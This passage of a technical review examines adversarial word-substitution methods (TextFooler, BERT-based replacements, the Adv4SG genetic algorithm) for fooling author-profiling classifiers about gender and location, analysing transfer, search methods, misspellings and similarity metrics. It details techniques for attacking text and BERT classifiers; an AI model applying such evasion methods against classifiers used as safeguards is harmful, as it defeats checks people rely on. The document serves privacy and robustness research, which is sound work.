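The neighbours are often recognisable as versions of the original words, but they break the grammar. Masked BERT tends to produce smoother text with a different meaning. Dropout BERT sometimes stays closer to the original, replacing "job" with "position" and "guy" with "kid", but it also replaces "better" with "less" and "asap" with "vs". Emmery and colleagues looked through the output and judged that dropout often preserved more of the meaning than masking, although human raters found its changes no harder to spot.

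Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, counted how many candidate replacements were true synonyms. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in news reports, collected 30 candidates for each, and looked them up in WordNet, a database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 embedding neighbours were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in the wrong sense, and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. Masked BERT produced even fewer synonyms in the right sense, averaging 0.08.

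These figures probably understate the quality of the candidates. WordNet's suggestions for "strong" in the wine sentence do not include "powerful", so Chiang and Lee's method would presumably not have counted it as a synonym. They did not ask people to judge the words outside WordNet's lists, and they did not test dropout. Still, if fewer than one candidate in a hundred is a listed synonym in the right sense, a program that picks whichever candidate best fools a classifier will rarely pick a synonym.

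### How well the changes transferred

The target classifiers were trained on a third party's collection of tweets by 4,620 users. Crowd workers had judged each user's gender from that user's profile. One target was a logistic regression model of the same design as the substitute. The other was N-GrAM, which had done well in earlier profiling research. N-GrAM is also linear, but it counts six-character sequences as well as words and word pairs, so it can pick up parts of words and unusual spellings.

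Emmery and colleagues trained substitute classifiers on three collections. The first was the self-labelled tweets, the kind of data an author could realistically gather. The second was 47,211 tweets that other researchers had assembled to study hate speech. These are freely available but poorly suited to the task, since most of the people in the collection contributed a single tweet. The third was the target classifier's own training data, which an author would almost never have.

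The test used 200 documents, 110 by men and 90 by women, so always guessing "male" would be 55% accurate. The table shows each target classifier's accuracy in percent. "LR" stands for logistic regression.

| Changes | Hate-speech tweets: LR | N-GrAM | Self-labelled tweets: LR | N-GrAM | Target's own data: LR | N-GrAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 94.0 |
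| Neighbours, no checks | 54.0 | 85.5 | 35.5 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Masked BERT, no checks | 41.5 | 79.0 | 12.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| Dropout BERT, no checks | 43.0 | 77.5 | 17.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| Neighbours, with checks | 70.5 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 91.0 | 37.5 | 70.0 |
| Masked BERT, with checks | 64.0 | 88.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 38.0 | 72.5 |
| Dropout BERT, with checks | 65.0 | 88.5 | 75.5 | 89.0 | 43.5 | 71.5 |

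(The 0.9 in the last column must be an error, perhaps for 9.0, because a single document out of 200 is already 0.5%.)

The most realistic result is the 42.0% accuracy for N-GrAM with the self-labelled tweets and masked BERT. The obfuscator had neither the target's data nor its design, yet it cut accuracy from 94.0% to below chance. Accuracy fell much further when the obfuscator lacked only one of the two. It fell to 8.5% with the right data but the wrong design, and to 12.0% with the right design but the wrong data.

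When the substitute had the same design as the target and was trained on the target's own data, the two were the same model, and accuracy fell to zero. This confirms that the search works, but the result is not realistic. Someone who wants to hide a trait would still be better off with accuracy near chance.

BERT's candidates transferred better than the embedding neighbours. One likely reason is that the neighbours still had to pass the similarity threshold of 0.7, even with the other checks turned off, while BERT could propose any word that fitted the context. Testing the candidates on the substitute also mattered. When the program instead took masked BERT's top candidate for each word, the accuracy of the two targets fell only to 59.5% and 78.5%.

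Cruder methods were less effective. Replacing letters with digits, as in "l33t", lowered accuracy to 77.5% for logistic regression and 83.5% for N-GrAM with the self-labelled substitute. Swapping two letters in the middle of a word had almost no effect. A profiler can also undo such changes fairly easily by normalizing the spelling.

### What makes a good substitute

Without the checks, training on the self-labelled tweets produced a better substitute than training on the hate-speech tweets in every comparison, probably because the resulting substitute was a better profiler. It was right 89.0% of the time on the target's test data, while the substitute trained on hate-speech tweets was right 62.0% of the time.

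The algorithm stops changing words once the substitute classifier mislabels the document. If the substitute already mislabels the original, the algorithm as written would return the first altered version it tested, with only one word changed. The poorer substitute mislabeled about 38% of the test data, so a large share of the test documents may have stayed almost unchanged. That could account for much of the 41.5% accuracy that remained after the masked BERT changes.

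With the checks on, the hate-speech substitute instead did better against logistic regression, by 7.5 to 12 points. Emmery and colleagues don't discuss this exception, and it has no obvious explanation. This substitute's predictions for long documents may have been harder to overturn, so the program made more changes before stopping.

The test documents also seem to have been unusually easy to classify. The self-labelled substitute correctly classified 89.0% of the target's test data but only 72.5% of its training data. It was trained on neither set, so the gap must come from the documents themselves. On more typical documents the substitute would have made more mistakes, and its changes would probably have transferred less well to the target.

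The researchers took the last 200 documents without shuffling, and one author could supply up to 25 of them, so as few as eight people could have written the whole sample. At the collection's average of about 13 documents per author, there would have been around 16. One person's documents are written in similar ways, so attacks on them tend to succeed or fail together, and the sample is effectively smaller than 200. Large differences, such as 12% versus 76%, are probably real, but differences of a few points between masked and dropout BERT mean very little.

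Computing requirements are not a serious obstacle. According to the notes that Emmery and colleagues published with their code, the BERT methods took about two hours for the 200 documents on a single graphics card, or 36 seconds per document. The similarity ranking took most of that time. The neighbour method took only minutes but needed about 30 gigabytes of memory to hold the word vectors.

### Why the checks cost so much

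With the part-of-speech and sentence-similarity checks on, word changes chosen using the self-labelled substitute classifier left accuracy at about 76% for logistic regression and 89% for N-GrAM, both far above chance. The checks appear to make the attack less effective.

The simpler reason an attack fails is that the program runs out of candidate replacements. Tests in which the substitute and the target are the same model show this, because transfer can't fail there. Accuracy was still between 37.5% and 43.5% with the checks on replacements, compared with zero without them. In the documents that were still classified correctly, no series of permitted replacements that the program tried changed the label.

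The checks also make the changes transfer less well. Using masked BERT without checks, the program lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 88.5 points when it had the target's own training data and by 76.5 points when it had the self-labelled tweets. With the checks, the drops were 50.5 and 12.5 points, so only about a quarter of the effect remained when the program used different training data.

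The stopping rule helps to explain this, because a program that stops as soon as the substitute's label changes may leave the text barely past the decision boundary. In the invented example, the substitute's sum ended at −0.3. Suppose the target has slightly different weights: 0.6 for "omg", −0.3 for "game", 0.4 for "sooo", 0.2 for each exclamation mark, 0.1 for "wow" and zero for the rest. The original post scores 1.1 on this model too, but the altered one scores 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.2, so its label is still "female". Checks make such narrow results more likely, because they remove many of the candidates that would have changed the score a lot.

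The comparison may also exaggerate how much the checks weaken the attack. A caption in the paper suggests that only the runs with checks used TextFooler's stopping rule, but the algorithm as printed applies it to every run. If the unchecked runs continued after the label had changed, they would have pushed the text further past the classifier's decision boundary, and part of the difference in results would be due to the longer search.

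TextFooler's changes generally transfer poorly from one classifier to another. Jin and colleagues took altered film reviews that had fooled one classifier and tested them on two others. Those two classified between 74.9% and 90.2% of the reviews correctly, even though all three classifiers were trained on the same data. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several methods of altering text and found that TextFooler's changes transferred worst.

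Checks can weaken an attack less than this when the obfuscator can query the target directly. TextFooler used both checks when it lowered accuracy to 11.5% in the film-review test, and removing the sentence-similarity check lowered accuracy only a little further, to 6.2%. Tweets may be harder because many of their gendered words are slang, names and exclamations, which have few substitutes of the same part of speech. Emmery and colleagues did not test the two checks separately, so it is unclear which one weakened their attack more.

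Stricter checks can make the method fail most of the time. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people generally agreed that the altered reviews kept their meaning. This required a similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences. They also added a grammar checker. On short film reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Removing only the word threshold raised the rate to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% for the sentence threshold and 11.6% for the grammar checker. Much of TextFooler's success therefore depended on replacement words that were only loosely similar to the originals.

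The same is probably true of gender. The closest substitutes for a revealing word are often revealing too, such as "husband" for "hubby", and a word that would change the classifier's label tends to differ more in meaning.

A replacement can pass the checks and still be bad. Chiang and Lee measured how well word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other candidates, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. It scored 0.433 against other forms of the same word, which is worse than guessing, so a high threshold favours changes like "recommend" to "recommends" over real synonyms. The sentence encoder did no better, since replacing words with their antonyms lowered its similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

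An author can make these judgements more reliably than either check. Emmery and colleagues suggest a tool that shows the author a longer list of candidates and how each would change the substitute's prediction. The author would see that "labour" can't replace "job" in a tweet, and could keep a useful replacement that an automatic check would have rejected. Nobody used the program this way in the experiment, so we don't know how much accuracy would fall if an author chose the words.

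### Batches of tweets and single posts

Each of the 200 documents was a batch of up to 100 tweets by one author, and the classifier gave each batch one label. The results therefore apply to a profiler who reads a good part of someone's timeline. The test is demanding in one respect, because the obfuscator has to outweigh all the evidence in a batch.

It also gives the obfuscator more words to choose from. The BERT methods could target up to 50 words per document, taking the most revealing ones from anywhere in the batch. It is unclear what share of the text this was. The paper gives an average of 269 tokens (words and punctuation marks) per document for the target's collection, but its totals of 67.2 million tokens and 59,075 documents imply about 1,137. Fifty words would be 19% of the smaller average and 4% of the larger. The larger average is more plausible for full batches, since 269 tokens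 would leave fewer than three per tweet.

Changing the label for a batch does not necessarily disguise every tweet in it. If the program replaced 50 words that each occurred once, at least half of the tweets in a full batch of 100 would stay unchanged. A profiler who looked at one of those tweets alone would find the original cues intact.

The experiment also doesn't show how often the method would change the label of a single post. Replacing one word might be enough, but the program can do nothing if none of the post's few revealing words has a usable replacement. The hate-speech collection consisted mostly of single tweets by different people, but Emmery and colleagues used it only to train a substitute classifier and didn't test the word changes on it.

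The program rewrote whole batches of posts after the fact, but in practice, an author who starts using it today already has a timeline full of older posts. Unless they delete or replace those, the new posts have to outweigh them. Emmery and colleagues propose that future programs might generate a single short tweet that shifts the prediction for a long history of posts. Such a tweet could be slightly odd without attracting much attention, but it would do nothing against a profiler who labels each post separately.

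## Flipping the prediction with as few changed words as possible

Someone about to publish a single tweet usually wants to change its label while altering very little of it. An edit budget sets a limit by fixing the largest number or share of words that the obfuscator may change. The task is then to find a new text x′ that meets two conditions:

l_y(x′) < max l_i(x′), taken over all labels i other than y

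s(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here y is the author's true label, l_i is the classifier's score for label i, s is the number of words that differ between the two texts, and ε is the budget. The first condition means some other label scores higher than the true one. The margin is the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, and the obfuscator tries to push it below zero.

Testing every altered version of a text is usually impractical. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of versions as (T + 1)^W − 1 for a text of W words with T candidate replacements each. A 15-word tweet with eight candidates per word has about 206 trillion. Allowing at most three changed words reduces this to 239,800, and allowing only one reduces it to 120. A program can easily try all 120, so the choice of search method matters mainly when a post is long or needs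 several changes.

### Greedy and population-based search

A greedy search makes whichever single replacement lowers the margin most, keeps it, and repeats. TextFooler uses a faster version that ranks the words once and then works down the list. If the classifier only adds up word weights, the full greedy search finds the smallest possible set of changes, because the effect of one replacement doesn't depend on the others. The ranked version can waste changes on revealing words that have no useful replacement. In a neural network, the effect of a replacement depends on the rest of the text, so even the full greedy search can start with a change that doesn't lead to a flipped prediction.

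Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the best versions at each step. A genetic algorithm, the best-known population-based method, also keeps many altered versions, but it combines them at random and favours those that come closest to fooling the classifier. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used one to flip the labels of 97% of the film reviews that a classifier had labelled correctly. A simpler baseline flipped 52%, but it chose its words at random, so it was a weak comparison.

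Yoo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving every search method the same candidates and checks. The table shows their results for short film reviews classified by an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word. The success rate is the share of correct predictions that the changes made wrong. Each query is one run of the classifier.

| Search method | Success rate | Queries per success |
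|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 36.2% | 27 |
| Full greedy | 38.4% | 29 |
| Beam search, eight versions kept | 38.6% | 127 |
| Genetic algorithm | 39.0% | 375 |

The genetic algorithm used 13 times as many queries as the full greedy search and gained less than one point. In a test on longer Yelp reviews that every method flipped, it changed 5.1% of the words, compared with 3.2% for beam search, 3.4% for full greedy search and 6.9% for the ranked search.

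### How Adv4SG chooses words and replacements

*Adversary for Social Good* (Li, Chen and Wu, 2022) adapted Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm to author profiling. Its program, Adv4SG, uses a substitute classifier to choose its changes, whereas an earlier program, from *Turning Attacks into Protection* (2021), had to query the target classifier.

Adv4SG begins by scoring the importance of each word:

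importance of word i = saliency × largest achievable drop

Saliency is the derivative of the true label's score with respect to the word's vector, or roughly how sensitive the score is to a small change in that vector. The author can calculate it because the substitute model is their own. The second factor is the largest drop in the true label's score that any candidate replacement for the word can produce. (The printed formula uses "argmax", which would return a word instead of a number, so it is presumably a mistake for "max".) A revealing word with no useful replacement therefore gets a low importance score.

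The program then turns these scores, r, into selection probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(rᵢ) / Σ e^(rⱼ)

Important words come up more often, but any word can be selected.

The program considers two kinds of replacement for each word: words with a similar meaning and misspellings that look or sound like the original. For the first kind, it takes up to eight neighbours from counter-fitted vectors, discards any that are too far from the original word, and keeps the half that a language model rates as fitting best with the surrounding words. For the second, it adds, deletes, swaps or replaces a character inside the word, or substitutes a number that looks or sounds similar, as in "str8" for "straight". The first and last letters normally stay the same, and the program never changes a word again after misspelling it. From both kinds, it picks the replacement that gives the wanted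 label the highest score.

### One generation on a short post

Suppose a woman wants a classifier to label the invented tweet "omg this game is sooo good!! gonna play it again after work tonight" as "male". The tweet has 13 words, so a budget of 25% allows three changes. The substitute classifier uses the same made-up weights as in the earlier examples (+0.8 for "omg", +0.5 for "sooo", −0.6 for "game" and +0.2 for each exclamation mark), and the new words have a weight of zero. The sum is again 1.1, which gives "male" a probability of 0.25.

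In a classifier like this, a word's saliency is its weight. If the best candidate for "omg" is "wow", with a weight of zero, the largest possible drop is 0.8 and the importance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the best candidate for "sooo" is "very", at −0.1, the importance is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the best candidate for "game" is "match", at −0.7, the importance is −0.6 × 0.1 = −0.06. The other ten words score zero. Softmax turns these scores into a 13% chance of being selected for "omg", just under 10% for "sooo", and about 7% for each of the others.

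To mutate a post, Adv4SG selects a word with these probabilities and replaces it with its best candidate. It mutates the original many times to produce its first population. In this example the population has only four members.

| Version | Change | Sum | Probability of "male" | Chance of being drawn as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | omg → wow | 0.3 | 0.43 | 32% |
| B | sooo → very | 0.5 | 0.38 | 29% |
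| C | game → match | 1.0 | 0.27 | 20% |
| D | work → wrok | 1.1 | 0.25 | 19% |

None of the four is labelled "male" yet, so the program builds a second generation. It keeps version A, the best so far, and fills the other three places with children. For each child it draws two parents, favouring those with higher scores, and copies each word from one parent or the other at random, a step called crossover. A child of A and B has a one in four chance of getting both "wow" and "very", which would bring the sum to −0.3 and flip the label.

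As printed, however, the algorithm always mutates a child before testing it. If the mutation replaces "game" with "match", the sum becomes −0.4 and the probability of "male" is 0.60. The program then stops and returns "wow this match is very good!! gonna play it again after work tonight".

Two changes would have been enough. The score depends only on the classifier's output, not on how many words were changed. The number of changes stays low only because the program starts from versions with one change, stops at the first success, and gives up when the best version reaches the budget. A simple improvement would be to try restoring each original word at the end and keep it wherever the label stays flipped.

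### Results on tweets

Li and colleagues tested Adv4SG on 13,926 tweets labelled by gender, 9,281 tweets labelled with one of four regions of the United States, and 25,176 blog texts labelled by gender and age. They trained the classifier, a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads text in both directions), on 80% of each collection. Adv4SG could change up to 25% of the words in a text. The table shows the results for tweets.

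| | Gender | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original tweets | 62.25% | 47.76% |
| Accuracy after the changes | 18.42% | 2.19% |
| Average length in words | 15 | 31 |
| Average number of words changed | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Flipped with at most one change | 57% | 57% |

The accuracies after the changes appear to be averages over several settings for the population size and the number of generations. For gender, the accuracy of 18.42% is far below chance, so a profiler could exploit it by reversing the predicted label. The location texts may not all be single tweets, since they average 31 words, which is a lot for the 140-character limit Twitter had when other researchers collected them, in or before 2010.

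The 57% for gender must be a share of all the tweets the program tried to flip, not only of its successes. With up to three changes, the share rose to 76%. If these were shares of the successes, the remaining 24% would have needed at least four changes, and the average number of changes would be at least 1.9 instead of 1.4.

In one example, replacing "queso" with "cheese" changed the predicted region from South to Northeast. In another, replacing "awesome" with "amazing" and "check" with "chechk" changed the label from "male" to "female". The classifier had initially given "male" only 53.46%.

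These results come from the easiest case for the obfuscator, because the substitute classifier was also the target. Emmery and colleagues' comparable result is the drop to zero accuracy, not their results for a classifier the author couldn't see.

Li and colleagues also compared Adv4SG with five other methods.

| Method | Gender: success rate | Gender: words changed | Location: success rate | Location: words changed |
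|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv4SG | 74.03% | 12.18% | 97.40% | 7.65% |
| Particle swarm | 67.80% | 12.72% | 94.70% | 7.33% |
| TextBugger | 62.34% | 21.37% | 82.91% | 11.58% |
| Genetic algorithm | 55.84% | 16.28% | 85.71% | 9.00% |
| Greedy | 45.45% | 16.73% | 76.62% | 10.73% |
| WordBug | 32.47% | 29.56% | 55.84% | 18.75% |

Particle swarm is another population-based search, in which each version also borrows words from the best versions found so far. TextBugger and WordBug are greedy, and WordBug uses only misspellings. Most of the methods differ in both candidates and search, so we can't tell from their ranking which search works best. The greedy version did use Adv4SG's own candidates, but it replaced one selected word at a time instead of comparing every possible change. A full greedy search would probably have done better. WordBug changed 29.56% of the words on average, so the 25% limit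 can't have applied to every method.

The samples also seem to have been small. Nine of the twelve success rates match a fraction of 77 to two decimal places, such as 57/77 (74.03%) and 75/77 (97.40%). According to the paper, the comparison used half of the correctly classified test texts, which would be nearly 870 tweets for gender. If the sample was actually 77 texts, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and Adv4SG's lead over particle swarm could be chance, though its lead over WordBug is much too large to be.

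Adv4SG's success rates on the two blog tasks were 82.28% and 88.61%, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figure is for age and which is for gender.

### What deliberate misspellings add

Li and colleagues also ran the search with only some of its components.

| Version | Gender: success rate | Location: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings only | 44.16% | 58.75% |
| Similar words only | 55.84% | 85.71% |
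| Both | 71.73% | 92.40% |
| Both, with word importance | 74.03% | 97.40% |

Adding misspellings to the similar words raised the success rate by about 16 points for gender and 7 for location. Choosing words by importance added only two to five points, possibly because softmax gives nearly equal probabilities when the scores are small. In the example, an irrelevant word was still about half as likely to be chosen as "omg".

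Misspellings work because the classifier has a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each word, and a word outside that vocabulary, like "chechk", gets the vector for "unknown". The author can therefore remove a cue that has no good synonym, while a human reader still recognises the word. But such a misspelling adds no real evidence for the other label, which may be why misspellings did worse than similar words when used alone.

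Swapping letters had almost no effect in Emmery and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their classifiers labelled batches of up to 100 tweets. Misspelling one "omg" leaves any others in the batch unchanged, whereas a single tweet may contain only one.

More recent classifiers have no "unknown" vector for misspelled words, but they can still be vulnerable to typos. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into pieces it knows. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "ness" and "s". As with synonyms, the effect depends on which word the author changes. One typo in the most informative word of a sentence lowered BERT's accuracy at judging sentiment from 92.9% to 69.0%, while a typo in a random word lowered it only to 86.1%.

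But a profiler can undo many of these changes. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), swapping two letters in a well-chosen word cut BERT's accuracy on a similar task from 90.3% to 64.1%. When another model first guessed the intended words, accuracy recovered to 88.3%. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, report that many industrial systems correct spelling before they analyse a text. They also warn that standardising a text can remove useful traces of dialect, so a profiler who corrects everything might also lose gendered spellings such as "sooo". Large language models may not need this correction, since *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes GPT-4 as approaching human resilience to misspellings.

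### Why some posts flip more easily

A classifier that performs poorly often has a small margin even when it is right, so a small change to the text can flip its prediction. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) attacked several classifiers with a genetic algorithm. On the same film reviews, a convolutional network fell from 76.83% accuracy to 5.82%, while the more accurate BERT fell from 84.24% to 19.51%. The algorithm changed about 21% of the words, whereas a rival method changed 13% and left the convolutional network at 27.58%. Some of the algorithm's advantage may come from making more changes, and accuracies can be compared fairly only when the methods have the same limit on word changes.

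Stronger classifiers are still vulnerable. For a Tilburg master's thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Stylometry Using TextFooler*, Yang (2024) let TextFooler query a BERT classifier trained on Reddit posts and change at most 10% of the words. Accuracy fell from 76.85% to 31.94% for age and from 79.91% to 38.89% for gender, based on the counts of successful and failed attacks. (The thesis mistakenly reports the remaining accuracies as the drops, and its abstract also swaps age and gender.) In one failed attack, TextFooler changed "mom" to "momma" and "husband" to "hubby", which preserved both the meaning and the evidence that the author was a woman.

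Li and colleagues suggest that location was easier to disguise than gender because it had four labels. The disguise succeeds if the classifier predicts any of the three wrong regions, whereas a gender classifier has only one wrong label. The true region may also have the highest score with well under half of the total. However, the algorithm as printed picks one wrong label in advance and stops only when the classifier predicts that label, which would remove much of this advantage.

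The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because Singh and colleagues found four-topic news classifiers harder to fool than two-label film-review classifiers. The accuracy of the convolutional network that sorted news, for example, fell only from 91.57% to 56.89%. Li and colleagues' location classifier was right less than half the time, and this may have mattered more than its four labels.

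Short posts need fewer changes because each word carries a larger share of the evidence, but a percentage budget also allows fewer changes. At 25%, Adv4SG can change three words in a 15-word tweet and none in a four-word reply, because the attack fails in the printed algorithm once the number of changes reaches the limit. Alzantot and colleagues had a success rate of 70% on sentences averaging nine words, compared with 97% on film reviews. They attributed the difference to length, although the two tasks also differed. Adv4SG's success rate was likewise lower for gender on Twitter than for either blog task.

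Longer texts need more word changes, but those changes make up a smaller share of the text. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) used beam search to fool classifiers that detect misinformation. In texts of about 1,972 words, the attack had to replace 4.8% of the words, or about 95, which is more than most people would want to check before posting.

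### Transfer to other types of classifier

To test transfer, Li and colleagues chose changes with each of four neural networks and tried them on all four. The M-GRU is a recurrent network similar to the BiLSTM. ConvNets is a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short stretches of text. The C-LSTM combines a convolutional network with an LSTM. The table shows the percentage of gender tweets that each target classifier got wrong after the changes.

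| Substitute | BiLSTM | C-LSTM | M-GRU | ConvNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 93.65 | 47.62 | 42.86 | 50.76 |
| C-LSTM | 36.36 | 90.91 | 33.33 | 42.42 |
| M-GRU | 34.62 | 46.51 | 88.46 | 65.38 |
| ConvNets | 51.72 | 58.62 | 55.17 | 89.66 |

When the substitute and the target were different, the target misclassified 33% to 65% of the tweets, averaging about 47%. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because a classifier as accurate as the BiLSTM gets about 38% of unaltered tweets wrong. The paper doesn't report how often each target misclassified the original tweets, or whether the researchers left out tweets that the target already got wrong. The right baseline is probably somewhat below 38%, since tweets that one classifier labels correctly tend to be easier for the others too.

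These samples also look very small, because all but two of the percentages match fractions with a denominator of 63, 33, 26 or 29, depending on the row. With 26 tweets, one tweet changes the result by almost four points, so the table can't establish which substitute works best. All four networks were also trained on the same data, which makes transfer easier.

### Using the method in practice

Adv4SG needs to know the author's true label, which Li and colleagues see as an obstacle because social media platforms have no verified record of most users' traits. This would be a problem for a platform that wanted to disguise every post automatically, but people who run the program on their own posts know their age and gender. A harder problem for them, which Emmery and colleagues' program shares, is that the substitute classifier may already mislabel a tweet that the profiler would label correctly,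 so the program leaves the tweet unchanged.

The search is also slow. Adv4SG took 37% less time on average than Alzantot and colleagues' algorithm, which had needed about five seconds for a short sentence and 43.5 seconds for a film review. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Adv4SG is still slower than the greedy methods. A few seconds wouldn't bother someone posting one tweet, but they would add up for a platform processing millions.

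Much of this work is probably unnecessary for short posts. With Li and colleagues' settings of 40 versions and up to ten generations, Adv4SG may run the substitute classifier more than 5,000 times on one tweet, assuming 13 candidates per word. Trying every one-word change to a 15-word tweet would take 195 runs. Since 57% of the gender tweets flipped with at most one change, an obfuscator could try all the one-word changes first and use the longer search only if none of them works.

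## What the changes do to meaning, fluency and usefulness

Even when the number of changed words is limited, a single bad replacement can make a post false, ungrammatical or absurd. Papers on obfuscation tend to describe all of these as a loss of "quality", but it helps to distinguish four properties: whether the new text means the same as the original, whether it is fluent, whether its changes escape the notice of readers who never saw the original, and whether it still serves a utility task. A utility task is some use of the text that should survive the changes, such as telling whether a review is positive.

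A text can have some of these properties and lack the others. In *IDT*, Faustini, Tonni and colleagues (2025) ran several obfuscators on the same product reviews from TrustPilot. The table shows some of the changes, including two by BAE and IDT. BAE uses BERT to propose replacements, and IDT is the researchers' own program. The verdicts in the table come from reading the sentences, not from the study's raters.

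| Change | Program | Same meaning | Fluent | Likely to go unnoticed | Still a positive review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recommend → reCommend | TextBugger | Yes | Apart from the capital | No | Yes |
| would recommend → would commended | TextFooler | Roughly | No | No | Yes |
| recommend → marry (a parcel company) | BAE | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| my sister → my wife | IDT | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

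### What the similarity scores measure

Researchers can't read thousands of altered texts, so they mostly rely on scores that compare each new text with its original. METEOR, a score from machine translation, counts matching words, and it accepts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. If m words match, precision P is m divided by the length of the new text, and recall R is m divided by the length of the original. The standard formula is:

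METEOR = [10PR / (R + 9P)] × [1 − 0.5 (c / m)³]

Here c is the number of unbroken stretches of matching words, so scattered matches lower the score. In the invented tweet "met my friend for lunch", replacing "friend" with "buddy" leaves four matches out of five, in two stretches. P and R are both 0.8, the second factor is 0.94, and the score is 0.75. Replacing "friend" with "enemy" also gives 0.75. But WordNet lists "ally" as a synonym for one sense of "friend", so "met my ally for lunch" scores 0.996, the same as an unchanged copy.

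METEOR also gives low scores to good paraphrases, because they use different words. *A4NT* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) reports that the best paraphrasing systems of the time scored only 0.35 to 0.4. A low score can therefore mean either that the meaning has changed or that the text expresses the same meaning in different words.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. Each word in the original gets the cosine similarity between its BERT vector, which depends on the surrounding words, and that of its closest match in the new text:

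R = (1 / n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)

The n vectors hᵢ come from the original text, and the vectors h′ⱼ come from the new text. P is the same average taken from the new text to the original, and the score is 2PR / (P + R). If one word is replaced in a 100-word review, the other 99 still have nearly perfect matches, so the score stays close to 1 whatever the new word is.

In practice, BERTScores fall only in the top part of the scale. In one of Faustini and colleagues' tests, an obfuscator failed, and its output had almost nothing in common with the reviews. The output's METEOR score was 0.01, but its BERTScore was 0.71. Another program turned a recommendation of a parcel company into "simply join some deliveries not use these weapons", and its average BERTScore on reviews of that kind was about 0.88. The difference between 0.96 and 0.98 may therefore matter more than it seems, but nobody has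 worked out how much meaning it represents.

Sentence-embedding similarity, which TextFooler uses to check sentences, compares whole texts instead of words. Chiang and Lee's experiment with antonyms showed how insensitive it is to changes in meaning. Faustini and colleagues report average similarities of around 0.25 on the gender task for most of their methods, even for Presidio, a tool that removes names and similar identifiers and leaves most reviews nearly intact. Two nearly identical texts should score close to 1, so the calculation probably contains an error.

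All of these scores compare a text only with its own original, so no edited text can score higher than an unchanged one. *Keep It Private* (Bao and Carpuat, 2024) tested ways of hiding the identity of Reddit authors and included an exact copy of the text as a baseline. The copy scored 100 out of 100 for both meaning and grammatical soundness, but it offered no protection. An attribution system placed the true author among its top eight guesses, out of 68,000 candidates, 93% of the time. Emmery and colleagues point out the same problem in their own results, where obfuscators that left texts unchanged more often got higher METEOR scores and BERTScores.

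A similarity score means little without the success rate, and even the two averages together can hide that the best-preserved texts are the ones that reveal the most about their writers. *PromptPET* (2026), which studies chatbot prompts, scores each prompt separately for privacy and usefulness and counts how many do well on both. Without obfuscation, 78.0% of the prompts were useful but revealing.

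### Which changes people notice

Emmery and colleagues asked six people whether a program had altered a text and, if so, which word had made them suspicious. They did not ask for ratings of meaning and fluency because the original tweets were full of errors and the batches were too long.

The researchers picked 20 short pieces, each made up of one or more tweets and at least 15 words long. Every rater judged the originals and three altered versions of each, 80 texts in all. Three raters saw changes chosen with the substitute classifier trained on self-labelled tweets, and the other three saw changes chosen with the one trained on hate-speech tweets. All the changes came from runs without the part-of-speech and sentence-similarity checks. The table shows how often the raters recognised an altered text and how often they could also point to a changed word.

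| Method | Self-labelled: text | Self-labelled: word | Hate-speech: text | Hate-speech: word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.0% | 86.7% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| Masked BERT | 61.7% | 43.3% | 63.3% | 58.3% |
| Dropout BERT | 63.3% | 43.3% | 78.3% | 70.0% |

Raters also wrongly flagged about 11% of the originals. They would have flagged the altered texts at about the same rate if the changes had been invisible, but the rate was 62%. Emmery and colleagues set a more lenient target of 25%, which the BERT methods also missed.

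The test may have made changes easier to detect than they would be on a real timeline. Each rater saw every tweet in four versions, which could arouse suspicion, and every altered text contained at least one change by each method. The raters also saw all the originals last, after 60 altered texts, which may have affected how many originals they flagged. Each percentage for altered texts comes from 60 judgements, so the two BERT methods differ by a single judgement in the first column. The gap between BERT and TextFooler is much too large to be due to chance.

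TextFooler was easier to spot even though its similarity scores were higher, if only slightly so with the self-labelled tweets. It changed fewer words than the BERT methods, and every unchanged word counts as a match. But the words it did change stood out, because the replacements often broke the grammar. Here is one headline in all its versions:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | trump criticizes kim jong un after missile launch |
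| TextFooler | tramp criticized kam yung jt after rocket start |
| Masked BERT | trump criticizes ha woman congressman after campaign launch |
| Dropout BERT | trump criticizes in at sin after bomb launch |

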